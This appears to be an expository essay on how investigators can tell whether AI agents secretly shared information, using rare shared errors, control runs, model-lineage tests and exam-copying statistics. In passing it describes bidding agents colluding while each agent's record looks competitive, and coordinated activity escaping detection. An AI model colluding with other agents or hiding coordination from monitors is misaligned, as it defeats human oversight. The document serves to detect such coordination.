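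Churilov also compared the models in pairs, dividing the number of names that both had invented by the number that at least one had invented. The average was 22 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini reached 34 percent, but Churilov could not tell whether this came from shared training data or similar ways of making up names. Two Claude models, though made by the same company, reached only 18 percent. These figures cover about 40,000 prompts for each model, and two models may have invented the same name in response to different prompts, so the figures are weak evidence of how often two agents working on the same task would invent the same name.

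Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported 127 invented package names common to all five models. The number fell partly because 26 of those names came from correct code, in which the name a programmer uses inside a program differs from the name under which the package is registered. All five models used these 26 names because they had written the code correctly.

By contrast, a model usually invents different academic references when it repeats a request. *GhostCite* (2026) measured how often 13 models repeated titles when given the same request for computer science papers. Its score is 1 minus the ratio of different titles to total citations, so it is zero if no title recurs. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real papers and 0.04 for invented ones. No model scored above 0.23 for invented papers.

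In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran each request three times on ten models. Of the references that appeared in only one run, 29 percent were real, compared with 89 percent of those that appeared in two or three. Databases confirmed 16.5 percent of the titles that only one model cited and 87 percent of those that two models cited. Some of the unconfirmed titles are also real, since a check of 75 references that Naser's software had classed as invented found that eight existed.

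*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) compared the references that models made up with false ones already circulating in the medical literature. The models rarely repeated any part of those existing false references.

The number of choices probably explains much of the contrast between packages and references. A package name is short, follows familiar conventions and often describes what the package does, so a given task may suggest only one or two plausible names. An invented reference needs authors, a title, a journal and a year. If a fresh run had an independent 30 percent chance of repeating each of these four parts, it would repeat the whole reference less than 1 percent of the time.

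Agents can also converge on a bad decision. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose every day between two identical roads that slowed as more agents used them. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4-mini, and the agents exchanged no messages. Every agent was told which road had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers might switch to it. About 96 percent of the agents then used the same road and took 95 minutes on average, when an even split would have taken 60. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

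Each agent had some indirect information about the others, because it knew its own recent travel times, which depended on what the others had done. But the agents converged immediately when Ezaki and colleagues introduced the tip and warning halfway through other runs. In the next round, no agent took the less crowded road. Someone who saw only the choices might well have suspected that the agents had made an agreement, but the same model had interpreted the same sentence in the same way 50 times. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction but did not settle on one road.

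### Random sampling and independence

Separate runs of one model can often produce the same output even though each run makes its own random choices. If two runs start from the same prompt and no channel connects them, what one run draws has no effect on the other, but their draws will still match often if one output is very likely. Similarly, two dice that are each loaded to show a six 90 percent of the time will show a double six 81 percent of the time, although neither affects the other.

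Independent runs can have strongly correlated errors, as defined by the formula for joint error. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of going wrong at one locus in ten and a 1 percent chance at each of the others, for an average error rate of 9.9 percent. Two runs would both go wrong at 8.1 percent of loci, nearly always the difficult ones, compared with about 1 percent if the average rate applied everywhere. The correlation between their errors would be 0.80. It arises because some loci are much harder than others, without either run influencing the other.

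*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) showed models lists of papers and recorded which ones they cited. Three runs of GPT-5 mini that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, produced patterns of preference with an average correlation of 0.973. This correlation compares how the model treated papers over 120 prompts, so single decisions may have varied more. When eleven models received identical lists, all eleven cited the same paper in 2.5 percent of cases. If every model had independently cited every paper at one common rate, this would have happened in about five cases in a million. A calculation that gave the models their own estimated rates for different papers, but still treated their decisions as independent, came much closer to the observed pattern of citations.

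An investigator therefore needs a base rate for each locus. In the uneven task example, the average of 9.9 percent is about nine times too low for the difficult loci and ten times too high for the easy ones.

Raising the temperature may not make a model's outputs much more varied. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that a model's outputs stayed similar across different sampling settings and prompts. The evidence on prompts is mixed, however. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that a single model often repeated itself and that different models gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing long passages word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, many compared it to a river.

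*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how far this goes. It finds that the answers about time consist of one dominant image and many rarer ones, and that time is among the least diverse topics. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above the earlier work's similarity threshold for convergence, because they answered the same request. Changing the prompt also reliably increased diversity. An overall similarity score is therefore a poor substitute for comparing specific variants. A rare image that two agents share might need an explanation, but likening time to a river is so common that sharing it needs almost none.

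Sampling makes runs diverge where several continuations are about equally likely. A small early difference can then lead two runs to different sources, methods and mistakes. A shared variant is better evidence of hidden information sharing if it depends on which continuation was sampled than if every continuation leads to it.

### Variants that remain informative

Some arbitrary details remain useful, such as the name of a fictitious survey or the complete details of a non-existent paper, but showing that they are rare takes more than a handful of fresh runs. If an invented name does not appear again in ten runs, its base rate could still be as high as 26 percent (at that rate, the name would be absent from all ten runs about one time in twenty). Showing by the same standard that the base rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a recurrence.

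Matching random choices are better evidence of contact when the randomness comes from outside the model. Language models asked to name a random number tend to return the same few numbers, so agreement on one of those is weak evidence. If agent A instead uses a program to generate a folder name of six random characters, each a digit or a letter from *a* to *f*, there are about 16.8 million possibilities, and the base rate can be calculated without control runs. However, programmers often start a random-number generator from a fixed seed so that others can reproduce their results, and 42 is a popular choice. Two agents that both write code with the seed 42 can draw exactly the same "random" sample without any contact.

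The closest equivalent to a damaged manuscript is a mistake that depends on an accident in one run. Suppose A downloads monthly figures for jobs added in 2024, but the connection breaks after August. A adds up the eight months it has and reports the sum as the total for the year. B reports the same total, even though it received all twelve months, according to its log. Copying is a much better explanation than B independently leaving out the same four months. If instead the website had failed for everyone after sending August, both agents would have been missing the same months, and the shared total would show only that they had used the same website.

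## Agreement inherited from a common source

Even when a shared error is too strange for two agents to have made independently, it may not be evidence of contact between them. All three main manuscripts of Seneca's satire have the error *fama(m)*, but this is not evidence that the copyist of V looked at S, because a single slip in their lost ancestor ω explains every later occurrence. If every agent on a task has the same error, it probably came from something they all used.

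An investigator who overlooks a common source will leave it out of the control runs and get a likelihood ratio that is much too high. Let q be the probability that A took its errors from something B also used, and s the probability that an agent using that source adopts any one of them. If B did not copy from A, the probability that B has all n of A's errors is:

```
q·sⁿ + (1 − q)·pⁿ
```

Suppose each error is as rare as the invented count of 61,742 households (p = 0.001), and B would adopt half of A's errors, whether from A or from a common source (c = s = 0.5). If copying and a common source are treated as alternatives, even a 1 percent chance of an unnoticed source greatly weakens the evidence for copying.

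| Errors A and B share | Ratio if q = 0 | Ratio if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 500 | about 84 |
| 3 | about 125 million | about 100 |

Additional shared errors add little evidence of hidden sharing, because a common source that contains one of them may well contain the rest. The likelihood ratio in favor of hidden sharing levels off at about 1/q, where q is the probability of a common source, however many odd figures the two tables have in common. To raise the ratio much above 100, the investigator has to show that this probability is below 1 percent.

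### What agents can inherit errors from

| Common source | How it could give A and B the same error |
|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned from text containing a wrong figure |
| Weights | Both agents run a model that tends to fill gaps in the same way |
| System prompt | The standing instructions for both agents misdate a survey |
| Retrieved page | Both agents' searches lead to the same unlabelled estimate |
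| Faulty tool | A calculator that both agents use rounds every rate down |
| Orchestrating agent's summary | The agent that assigns the work misstates a figure to both |

An orchestrating agent divides a task among other agents and briefs each of them. If it misread a document before agents A and B started, its summary of that document is a common source of their error. If it picked up the error from A's report and then included it in B's briefing, B copied from A through an intermediary. B's briefing could be identical in both cases, so the investigator needs to know when the orchestrating agent acquired the error.

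Training data can preserve errors as peculiar as any in a manuscript. One example is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". According to Gizmodo's *A scanning error created a fake science term*, it arose when software digitising old biology papers joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. Nearly 70 years after those papers appeared, the phrase turned up in research papers from Iran. Even this phrase may have arisen a second time there, through a translation error, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by only a dot.

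Language models now produce the phrase too. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports it in the output of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and suggests that many companies train on the same free data. If two agents both used the phrase, they would more likely have picked it up from old text in their training data than from each other. But an investigator may be unable to check this. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, notes that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data.

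Shared training text may also push models towards similar errors without supplying a particular phrase for them to repeat. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. The models answered between 74.5 and 81.5 percent correctly, and all four leaned the same way on the same features. The study attributes this shared lean to the web text that all four companies use. That is plausible, but models would also lean the same way if they guessed from what most writing systems are like.

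A habit in the weights can come from a small part of a model's training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. It traces the habit partly to rewards for such metaphors during the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

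Two agents that both call a software fault a "little goblin" may therefore share nothing but their model. The Decoder's figures also imply that responses in the Nerdy personality averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. If the agents used that personality, control runs of the same model with a different one would badly underestimate the base rate.

### Finding a model's relatives by its mistakes

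Developers often build new models from existing ones. They may train a model further on specialized data, merge its weights with another's, compress it or train it on a stronger model's answers. In July 2026, Keyu Zhang, Vadim Safronov and Andrew Martin, computer scientists at Oxford, published a method for telling from a model's answers alone whether it descends from a particular source model. They called it *Stemma*, after the textual critics' family tree. It treats multiple-choice questions as loci, models as witnesses and the options they choose as variants.

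The method starts with 3,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. It puts each question to the source model four times, moving the options round so that each appears once under every letter. It then looks for answers that meet four conditions:

- The answer is wrong, because related and unrelated models alike often give the right one.
- It is stable, meaning that the model chooses the same option in more than half of the four arrangements.
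- It is robust, meaning that the model on average gives this option at least as high a probability as its strongest rival. An answer with a wide margin is more likely to survive further training.
- It is uncommon among unrelated models. In practice, one unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, must choose the same option in fewer than half of its attempts.

*Stemma* ranks the remaining questions, favouring those with a wide margin and those where the unrelated model rarely agrees with the source model, and keeps the best 40. The suspect model answers these in all four arrangements, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source model's choice. In the terms used for copying, the unrelated model provides a rough check that p is low, while stability and robustness are meant to keep c high.

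Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 56 public models from five families and sorted the models into seven groups by descent. They compared 14 source models with every other model, which gave 770 pairs, 98 of them related and 672 unrelated. Models from the same company did not automatically count as related, and some of the unrelated pairs were different Qwen models with similar designs and training.

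*Stemma* reports two main measures. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1. *Stemma* reached 0.967. The detection rate at 1 percent false positives is the share of related pairs that score above a cut-off exceeded by at most 1 percent of unrelated pairs, which here is no more than six of 672. *Stemma* detected 86 of the 98 related pairs, or 87.8 percent. A score above the cut-off therefore multiplies the odds that two models are related by roughly 90.

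Selecting the questions made a large difference, even though every version of the test used 40.

| Questions used | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Sample of those the source model got wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Sample of those meeting all four conditions | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| Highest-ranked of those | 0.967 | 87.8% |

These results support the textual critics' preference for errors as evidence, and for rare errors over common ones. But the models were fairly small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and nobody had altered them to evade the test. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone of reusing a model based on a score alone.

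In another experiment that bears directly on agents, they ran each of seven models under eleven other settings without changing its weights. Some versions had a different system prompt, including one that told the model to be Stephen Hawking. Others received retrieved passages or instructions to reason step by step, or ran with different amounts of randomness. Over 1,260 pairs, the AUC was 0.995 and the detection rate was 93.5 percent. The detection rate was 96.4 percent in the half of the test where nearly all the related pairs had identical weights.

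The traits that best identify a model's family are therefore traits that its instances will share without any contact. An investigator who picks out A's strangest errors by checking that other companies' models rarely make them is repeating much of *Stemma*'s selection by hand. Suppose such an error appears in 5 percent of runs of other models but 95 percent of runs of the model that both A and B use. With c = 0.5, three shared errors of this kind give a ratio of about 1,150 if the base rate comes from the other models, and 1.08 if it correctly comes from the model A and B use.

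### Two companies' models with the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues found the most extreme agreement on the Helm leaderboard between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both models were wrong on about 3,090 of the 14,042 questions (about 22 percent), and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of those, differing on only about four. At the leaderboard's average rate of agreement, they would have differed on more than 1,200.

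Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues could explain this, because one appears to be a version of the other that can also process images, but they knew of no publicly stated relationship between text-unicorn and Palmyra. Writer's *HELM benchmark findings showcase Palmyra LLMs as leader in production-ready generative AI* (2024) presents Palmyra as the company's own model, with 72 billion parameters, and lists Google's PaLM 2 among the models it outperformed. The post also says that Palmyra tied for first place on MMLU among models in production, but doesn't name the other model. A tie would be little evidence of a common source, because two models can get the same number of questions right while making different mistakes.

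Four differences in about 3,090 joint errors are far too few for two independently developed models. The two products may have run the same weights, or nearly the same, under an arrangement that neither company announced. One model may have been trained on the other's answers, although that would probably have left more differences. A fault in the leaderboard could also have produced much the same agreement, for example if one model's answers were saved under both names or if requests meant for one model reached the other. In that case, the agreement would not be evidence about how either company built its model.

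The agreement rate is not enough to determine which of these explanations is correct, which model came first, or whether anyone broke a rule. Asking both models new questions through connections known to be separate would test for a fault in the leaderboard. If the models still agreed almost perfectly, the companies' development records could help establish how they were related.

There is also no sign that either model could read the other's answers during the test, so the two could have had more than 3,000 wrong answers in common without any contact.

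### One author in several communities

Outputs that look like the work of separate agents may come from the same agent. Moltbook, a social site where AI agents write the posts, opened in January 2026 with a design copied from Reddit. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, March 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same topics, such as philosophy, technology and trading, using about 74,000 posts and comments from Moltbook and 190,000 from Reddit, collected over two weeks.

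The Moltbook communities initially looked unusually alike. A program trained to identify a text's community from its wording was right 60.3 percent of the time on Moltbook and 74.1 percent on Reddit. Goyal and colleagues also compared the 200 most distinctive words of each pair of communities, using the same measure of overlap that Churilov used for invented package names. The average overlap was 0.340 on Moltbook and 0.221 on Reddit.

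But 33.8 percent of the Moltbook agents had posted in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5 percent of the Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues kept only authors who posted in a single community, most of the apparent sameness disappeared.

| | Moltbook, all authors | Moltbook, one community only | Reddit, one community only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community identified correctly | 60.3% | 80.2% | 73.5% |
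| Overlap of distinctive words | 0.340 | 0.194 | 0.253 |

Someone who treated the five communities as independent might have thought that they were influencing one another, when in many cases the same agent was writing in several of them. The agents also had recognisable styles. A program trained on ten texts by each of 50 authors correctly named the author of a text 80 percent of the time on Moltbook and 30 percent on Reddit. An investigator should therefore find out whether two accounts belong to one agent before asking whether two agents were in contact.

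The Moltbook result is a correlation. Goyal and colleagues did not know which models or prompts the agents used and could not rule out that these contributed to the similarities. The agents could also read one another's posts, so the study cannot show that the similarities between different agents arose without contact.

### Separating a common source from contact

The most direct check is to give isolated control runs every source that A and B had in common, including tools. Web pages should be supplied as saved copies, since a website may have corrected its figure in the meantime. If half of the runs also produce 61,742 households, B's figure needs no further explanation. If none of 300 runs does, the base rate is probably below 1 percent even with the common sources available.

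A dispute over an experiment on naming conventions shows why it is useful to test agents alone. Agents in a group met in pairs and tried to choose the same name for something, and the whole group eventually settled on one name. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, pointed out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that agents tested alone had no preference among the names, while groups favoured some over others. A small minority that always used a different name could also make the whole group switch. Training may explain why an agent repeats a name that has just worked, but not why a group switched names after meeting that minority.

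In the same experiment, groups running one Llama model sometimes abandoned a name for a "stronger" one without any such minority. Two groups with no contact could therefore end up with the same name, even though tests of single agents would show no preference for it. If the agents under investigation worked in groups, the control runs should also use isolated groups.

A further test is to change the suspected source for some agents. Suppose that B may have found the household count on a certain web page. The investigator gives some new copies of B the original page and others a version without the figure, and lets half of each group read A's work. A has to keep the original page throughout, or it may stop producing the figure and leave nothing to copy. If agents adopt half of what they see, the expected results are:

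| What the new copies of B can read | Share with the figure if it came from the page | Share with the figure if it came from A |
|---|---|---|
| Original page only | 50% | near 0% |
| Changed page only | near 0% | near 0% |
| Original page and A's work | 75% | 50% |
| Changed page and A's work | 50% | 50% |

The first row distinguishes between the two explanations. The last row shows only that B would copy the figure if it could, which is likely under either explanation. The same design works for a shared prompt or tool, but weights and training data are harder to change. Running B on another company's model usually replaces the weights but may leave much of the training text in common. Sometimes even the weights may stay the same, as an investigator who chose text-unicorn and Palmyra as unrelated models might have found.

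Finally, investigators can look for variants that arose after the runs began. Chiesa reasoned similarly about *actibus*. S has the correct words, so the error must have arisen after the branch leading to V and L had separated from S. Suppose A's log contains a first draft with the correct figure and a second with a wrong one, and no prompt or page contained the wrong figure. If B has the same wrong figure, it cannot have inherited it from those documents. Investigators can also create such a variant by planting a distinctive detail in A's work after the run starts.

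However, an error that appears late in a task can still have a cause that was present from the start. If the model often swaps two digits when it copies a long table, A and B may both do so an hour into the task because they have the same weights. A shared tool can also fail partway through the task. If a calculator that both agents use starts rounding incorrectly at two o'clock, both may report the same wrong total at three. The calculator's log would be the place to look for the cause.

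## Testing for more agreement than independence predicts

Exam boards have a similar problem. Two candidates who never saw each other's papers can choose many of the same wrong answers, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. To decide whether one candidate copied, a board has to estimate how many answers the two would have shared without copying.

### Observed and expected matches

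One approach looks only at shared mistakes. *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (Lewis and Thayer, 1998) describes an index that the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, used to judge whether two candidates agreed unusually often in their wrong answers. Such an index cannot detect copying if the candidate who supplied the answers made no mistakes.

James Wollack's 1997 ω (omega) index counts matching right answers as well as matching wrong ones. Sunbul and Yormaz (2018), in *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters*, set out the calculation for a suspected copier C and a suspected source S. The first step is to count the observed matches, the questions on which C and S chose the same option.

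The second step is to estimate how many matches to expect if C did not copy. The index treats S's answers as fixed. For each question i, a statistical model gives the probability that a candidate of C's ability would choose option v:

```
P(option v on question i) = e^(ξiv + λiv·θ) / Σh e^(ξih + λih·θ)
```

Here θ is the candidate's ability, measured in standard deviations from the average. Each option has an intercept ξ, which sets its general popularity, and a slope λ, which sets how its popularity changes with ability. Suppose the four options on a question have intercepts of 0, 0, −1 and −1 and slopes of 1, −1, 0 and 0. The first option is the right answer, and the second is a wrong answer that attracts weak candidates. Someone one standard deviation below average has a 71 percent chance of choosing the second option, compared with 10 percent for someone one standard deviation above.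 So if S chose the second option and C is weak, it is not surprising that C chose it too.

Let πi be the probability that C would choose the option S chose on question i. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches. If the questions are independent, the variance is the sum of πi(1 − πi). The index is the number of standard deviations by which the observed matches exceed the expected ones:

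```
ω = (observed matches − Σ πi) / √( Σ πi(1 − πi) )
```

For example, suppose C and S gave the same answer to 31 of 40 questions, and that πi is 0.8 for twenty questions, 0.5 for twelve and 0.25 for eight. The expected number of matches is 24 and the standard deviation is 2.77, so ω is 2.5. With many questions, ω roughly follows a normal distribution, so an honest pair would score at least that high about six times in a thousand.

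The generalised binomial test, which van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006) presented in *Detecting Answer Copying*, uses the exact distribution of the number of matches instead of the normal curve. The distribution can be built up one question at a time:

```
new P(m matches) = (1 − πi) · old P(m matches) + πi · old P(m − 1 matches)
```

If an honest pair has an 80 percent chance of matching on one question and a 50 percent chance on another, it has a 10 percent chance of no matches, 50 percent of one and 40 percent of two. The test adds up the probabilities of the observed number of matches and every higher number.

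Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014) proved in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* that flagging pairs with many matches is the best possible rule if the analyst knows the true probabilities. Their proof covers only tests based on the number of matches. Tests that also use which answers matched can do much better for agents.

### How often the exam tests are wrong

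Romero and colleagues also measured how often these tests flag honest pairs. They drew 100,000 pairs of Colombian schoolchildren who had sat the same exam in different rooms, and so could not have copied from each other. They set each test to flag one honest pair in a thousand. Over twelve exams, the numbers of honest pairs flagged per thousand were:

| Method of setting the threshold | S's answers treated as fixed | Both pupils' answers treated as random |
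|---|---|---|
| Exact distribution | 1.28 to 1.61 | 0.42 to 1.22 |
| Normal approximation | 0.52 to 1.07 | 0.23 to 0.99 |

With S's answers fixed, the exact distribution flagged too many honest pairs on every exam. It is exact only if the answer probabilities are right, and analysts have to estimate them. Romero and colleagues preferred the normal approximation with S's answers fixed, which flagged honest pairs at close to the target rate and detected the most simulated copying.

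However, pupils in different rooms often have different teachers, so these honest pairs lack a common source that classmates have. Romero and colleagues applied their preferred index within rooms and found that in a high proportion of rooms, more than 60 percent of pupils came under suspicion. They acknowledge that this could be because the pupils in a room came from the same grade of the same school. But suspicion was much less common in October, when only a third of pupils took the same subject at the same time, than in May, when all of them did. That pattern fits copying, although the two months involved different schools.

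Sunbul and Yormaz simulated an 80-question test. Among honest pairs in which both candidates were below average, ω flagged up to 11 percent, although even the loosest of their three thresholds should have flagged only 5 percent. Each group contained only 100 pairs, so part of the excess may be due to chance. They also simulated copiers who took 20 answers from a source. On difficult questions that separated strong and weak candidates poorly, ω flagged at least 93 percent of the copiers. On easy questions that separated them well, it flagged none in some groups. A strong candidate who copies the right answer to an easy question would probably have given that answer anyway.

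Both tests also miss small amounts of copying. According to Sunbul and Yormaz, *The Empirical Power and Type I Error Rates* (Zopluoglu and Davenport, 2012) found that when the source's ability was more than one standard deviation above average, the tests caught fewer than half of the copiers unless the copiers had taken half of the answers. When the source was more than two standard deviations above average, copiers had to take 80 percent of the answers for the tests to catch at least half of them.

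Maeda and Zhang (2017), in *An Algorithm to Improve Test Answer Copying Detection Using the Omega Statistic*, point out that the index also depends on an accurate estimate of C's ability, which copied answers distort. If C is weak but copies many right answers from S, the estimate of C's ability is too high, and the model overestimates how many of those answers C would have shared with S without copying. They propose finding the suspect answers first and leaving them out of the estimate.

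### Control runs instead of ability

An investigator can avoid this circularity with AI agents because the same agent can repeat the task from a fresh start, which C cannot do with an exam. For agent B, the investigator replaces πi with the base rate of each of A's variants, measured in isolated control runs with the same model, prompt and tools. Anything B may have copied does not affect these rates.

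The comparison has to involve both agents' outputs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that bidding agents can coordinate while each agent's own bids still look competitive. In that case, a test that uses only one agent's record flags a colluding agent no more often than an innocent one.

*A Data Mining Approach for Detecting Collusion in Unproctored Online Exams* (2023) uses a comparison group, much as one would use control runs, to distinguish normal similarity between students from unusually high similarity. The amount of similarity attributed to chance depends on what the comparison group or control runs have in common with the suspects.

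Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, show how much this can matter. They compared four ways of randomising the times of actions by social media accounts that might have been acting together. One method spread the times evenly over the whole period, so accounts that had all reacted to a viral post soon after it appeared looked coordinated. Another drew each account's times from the times when all accounts had reacted to that post, and the same behaviour then looked ordinary. In data on 26 known influence operations, the choice of method changed how detectable most kinds of coordinated activity appeared to be. Control runs that lack one of B's sources distort the result in the same way.

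### Ten loci, from counts to verdict

Suppose agent A produced a table of US unemployment rates for 2025 with ten distinctive variants. An investigator makes 300 isolated control runs and checks two other agents, B and C, for the same variants. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Variant in A's output | Control runs with it | Base rate | B has it | C has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months shortened to three letters | 240 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
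| 4.5 percent entered for October | 180 | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| Column headed "Jobless rate" | 150 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| Percent sign in every cell | 90 | 0.30 | no | yes |
| Footnote calling the figures provisional | 60 | 0.20 | no | yes |
| Outdated rate for March | 30 | 0.10 | no | yes |
| File named "labor_snapshot_v2" | 15 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| June and July rates swapped | 6 | 0.02 | yes | no |
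| Government shutdown dated to the wrong month | 3 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Survey of 61,742 households | 0 | at most about 0.01 | yes | no |

With 0.01 as the base rate for the household count, the base rates add up to 2.59 expected matches, and the standard deviation is 1.09. B and C each share six variants with A, so ω is 3.1 for both. An agent without contact would score that high about once in 1,100 runs according to the normal curve, but about once in 250 according to the exact distribution. The normal curve fits badly because there are only ten loci and most of the base rates are low.

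Suppose A, B and C belong to a group of 20 agents, which contains 190 pairs. To keep the chance of any false flag in the group at 5 percent, the investigator should flag a pair only if its result has a probability below 0.05/190, or about 1 in 3,800, and neither B's result nor C's is that improbable.

But the count of matches does not distinguish B from C, although C has only the six most common variants and B has three that few or no control runs produced. The likelihood ratio accounts for that difference. If copying agents adopt half of what they see, the ratio is about 1,900 for B and 5 for C. An investigator who expected one of the 190 pairs to have been in contact would put the odds at about 10 to 1 in favour of contact between A and B, and 38 to 1 against contact between A and C.

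A simpler remedy is to count only the variants with a base rate of 5 percent or less, much as *Stemma* selects its questions. The investigator has to choose this limit before looking at B and C. Four variants qualify, of which B has three and C has none. An agent without contact would have three or more about once in 37,000 runs, which is well below the threshold of 1 in 3,800.

The base rates are uncertain, since a variant that appeared in 3 of 300 runs could have a true rate of 2.6 percent. If the investigator uses the upper 95 percent limit for each of the four variants (7.7, 3.9, 2.6 and 1.0 percent), B's result has a probability of about 1 in 7,400, which still passes the test. B's output probably depends on A's, unless both agents used something that the control runs lacked. C's agreement with A is consistent with independence.

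These calculations also assume that the loci are independent. *A Randomization P-Value Test for Detecting Copying on Multiple-Choice Exams* (2023) presents a test that makes no assumptions about how candidates' answers are distributed, yet never exceeds its stated false-positive rate. An investigator can do something similar by comparing A with each complete control run. If r of the 300 runs share at least as many rare variants with A as B does, the investigator reports a probability of (r + 1)/301. Errors that tend to occur together will also do so in the control runs, so they cannot exaggerate the result. However, with 300 runs the probability can be no lower than 1 in 301, which is not low enough when there are 190 pairs.

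### How many runs it takes to show that a variant is rare

The household count is potentially the best evidence against B, but 300 runs cannot show how rare it is. If a variant has a base rate of p, the probability that none of n control runs produces it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest base rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
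```

| Control runs, none with the variant | Upper limit on the base rate | Likelihood ratio at that limit (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 51 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 |

The evidence an investigator can claim therefore strengthens only in proportion to the number of runs. If the household count appears even once, it takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to show that its base rate is below one in a thousand.

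The same runs can provide base rates for all ten loci, but agents with different prompts or tools need separate sets of runs. It makes sense to start with a small batch. A variant with a base rate of 10 percent has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30 runs, so if all of A's odd variants appear in the first batch, there may be little point in doing more runs.

The 95 percent confidence applies to each variant separately, so it can mislead an investigator who searches a long document for rare details. If A's output contains 200 details that each have a base rate of 1 percent, about ten of them will be absent from all 300 control runs by chance. An investigator who picks those ten will underestimate their base rates. Measuring the chosen variants again in new control runs corrects this.

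### Many agents make many more pairs

A group of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs. Even if none of them had any contact, a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag about 4,995 pairs. Keeping the chance of any false flag at 5 percent requires a threshold of about 1 in 10 million for each pair. Dividing the acceptable error by the number of comparisons is called a Bonferroni correction.

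Exam researchers already correct for multiple comparisons. According to Lewis and Thayer, the Educational Testing Service began using a correction based on the Bonferroni inequality in 1996. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* uses the closely related Šidák correction for 7,403 exams taken at the University of Porto. The courses had 247 examinees on average, and a course of that size has about 30,000 pairs of examinees.

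The cost of a strict threshold depends heavily on the base rates. Suppose A has ten variants, all independent and equally rare. To keep the chance of any false flag at 5 percent, another agent must share at least this many of them:

| Base rate of each variant | Only one pair tested | 20 agents (190 pairs) | 1,000 agents (499,500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
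| 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Testing half a million pairs instead of one requires only three more matches when the variants are rare. But if the variants are common, an agent that copied half of A's variants would go undetected even in a group of 20. The threshold is also easier to meet if the investigator can rule out most pairs beforehand. For example, if only 20 pairs could have opened the same folder, the threshold is 1 in 400.

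In a first screening, where a single false flag may not matter much, investigators can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the m pairs by probability, with the least likely result first, and find the last pair whose probability is no more than (i/m) × 0.05, where i is the pair's position in the list. They then flag that pair and all those before it. On average, at most 5 percent of the flags will be false. With 499,500 pairs, the threshold for the fiftieth is about 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 10 million.

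Romero and colleagues used this procedure to find suspicious examination rooms, with a much stricter limit on false flags. They note that its guarantee requires the honest comparisons to be independent. Comparisons between agents are often not independent, because every pair that includes agent A depends on the same output from A. If that output is close to what the model usually writes, A may look suspiciously similar to many other agents.

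Collecting more output from the same agents may not solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues analysed 24 days of auctions in which 39 bidders competed to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Honest pairs of bidders were so correlated that a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate needed a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. That was 20 to 32 times the threshold that sampling error alone would require, and observing for longer did not lower it.

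### Looking for groups instead of pairs

Ten agents that all shared information with one another form 45 pairs, so an investigator may be able to detect the group even if no single pair stands out. Iannucci and colleagues derived limits on when this is possible, assuming that the results for different pairs are independent. For a group of 10 among 1,000 agents, their formula implies that no method is reliable unless pairs inside the group pass at least about 22 percent of the time on a test that pairs with no shared information pass 5 percent of the time. For a group of 30, the minimum falls to about 13 percent.

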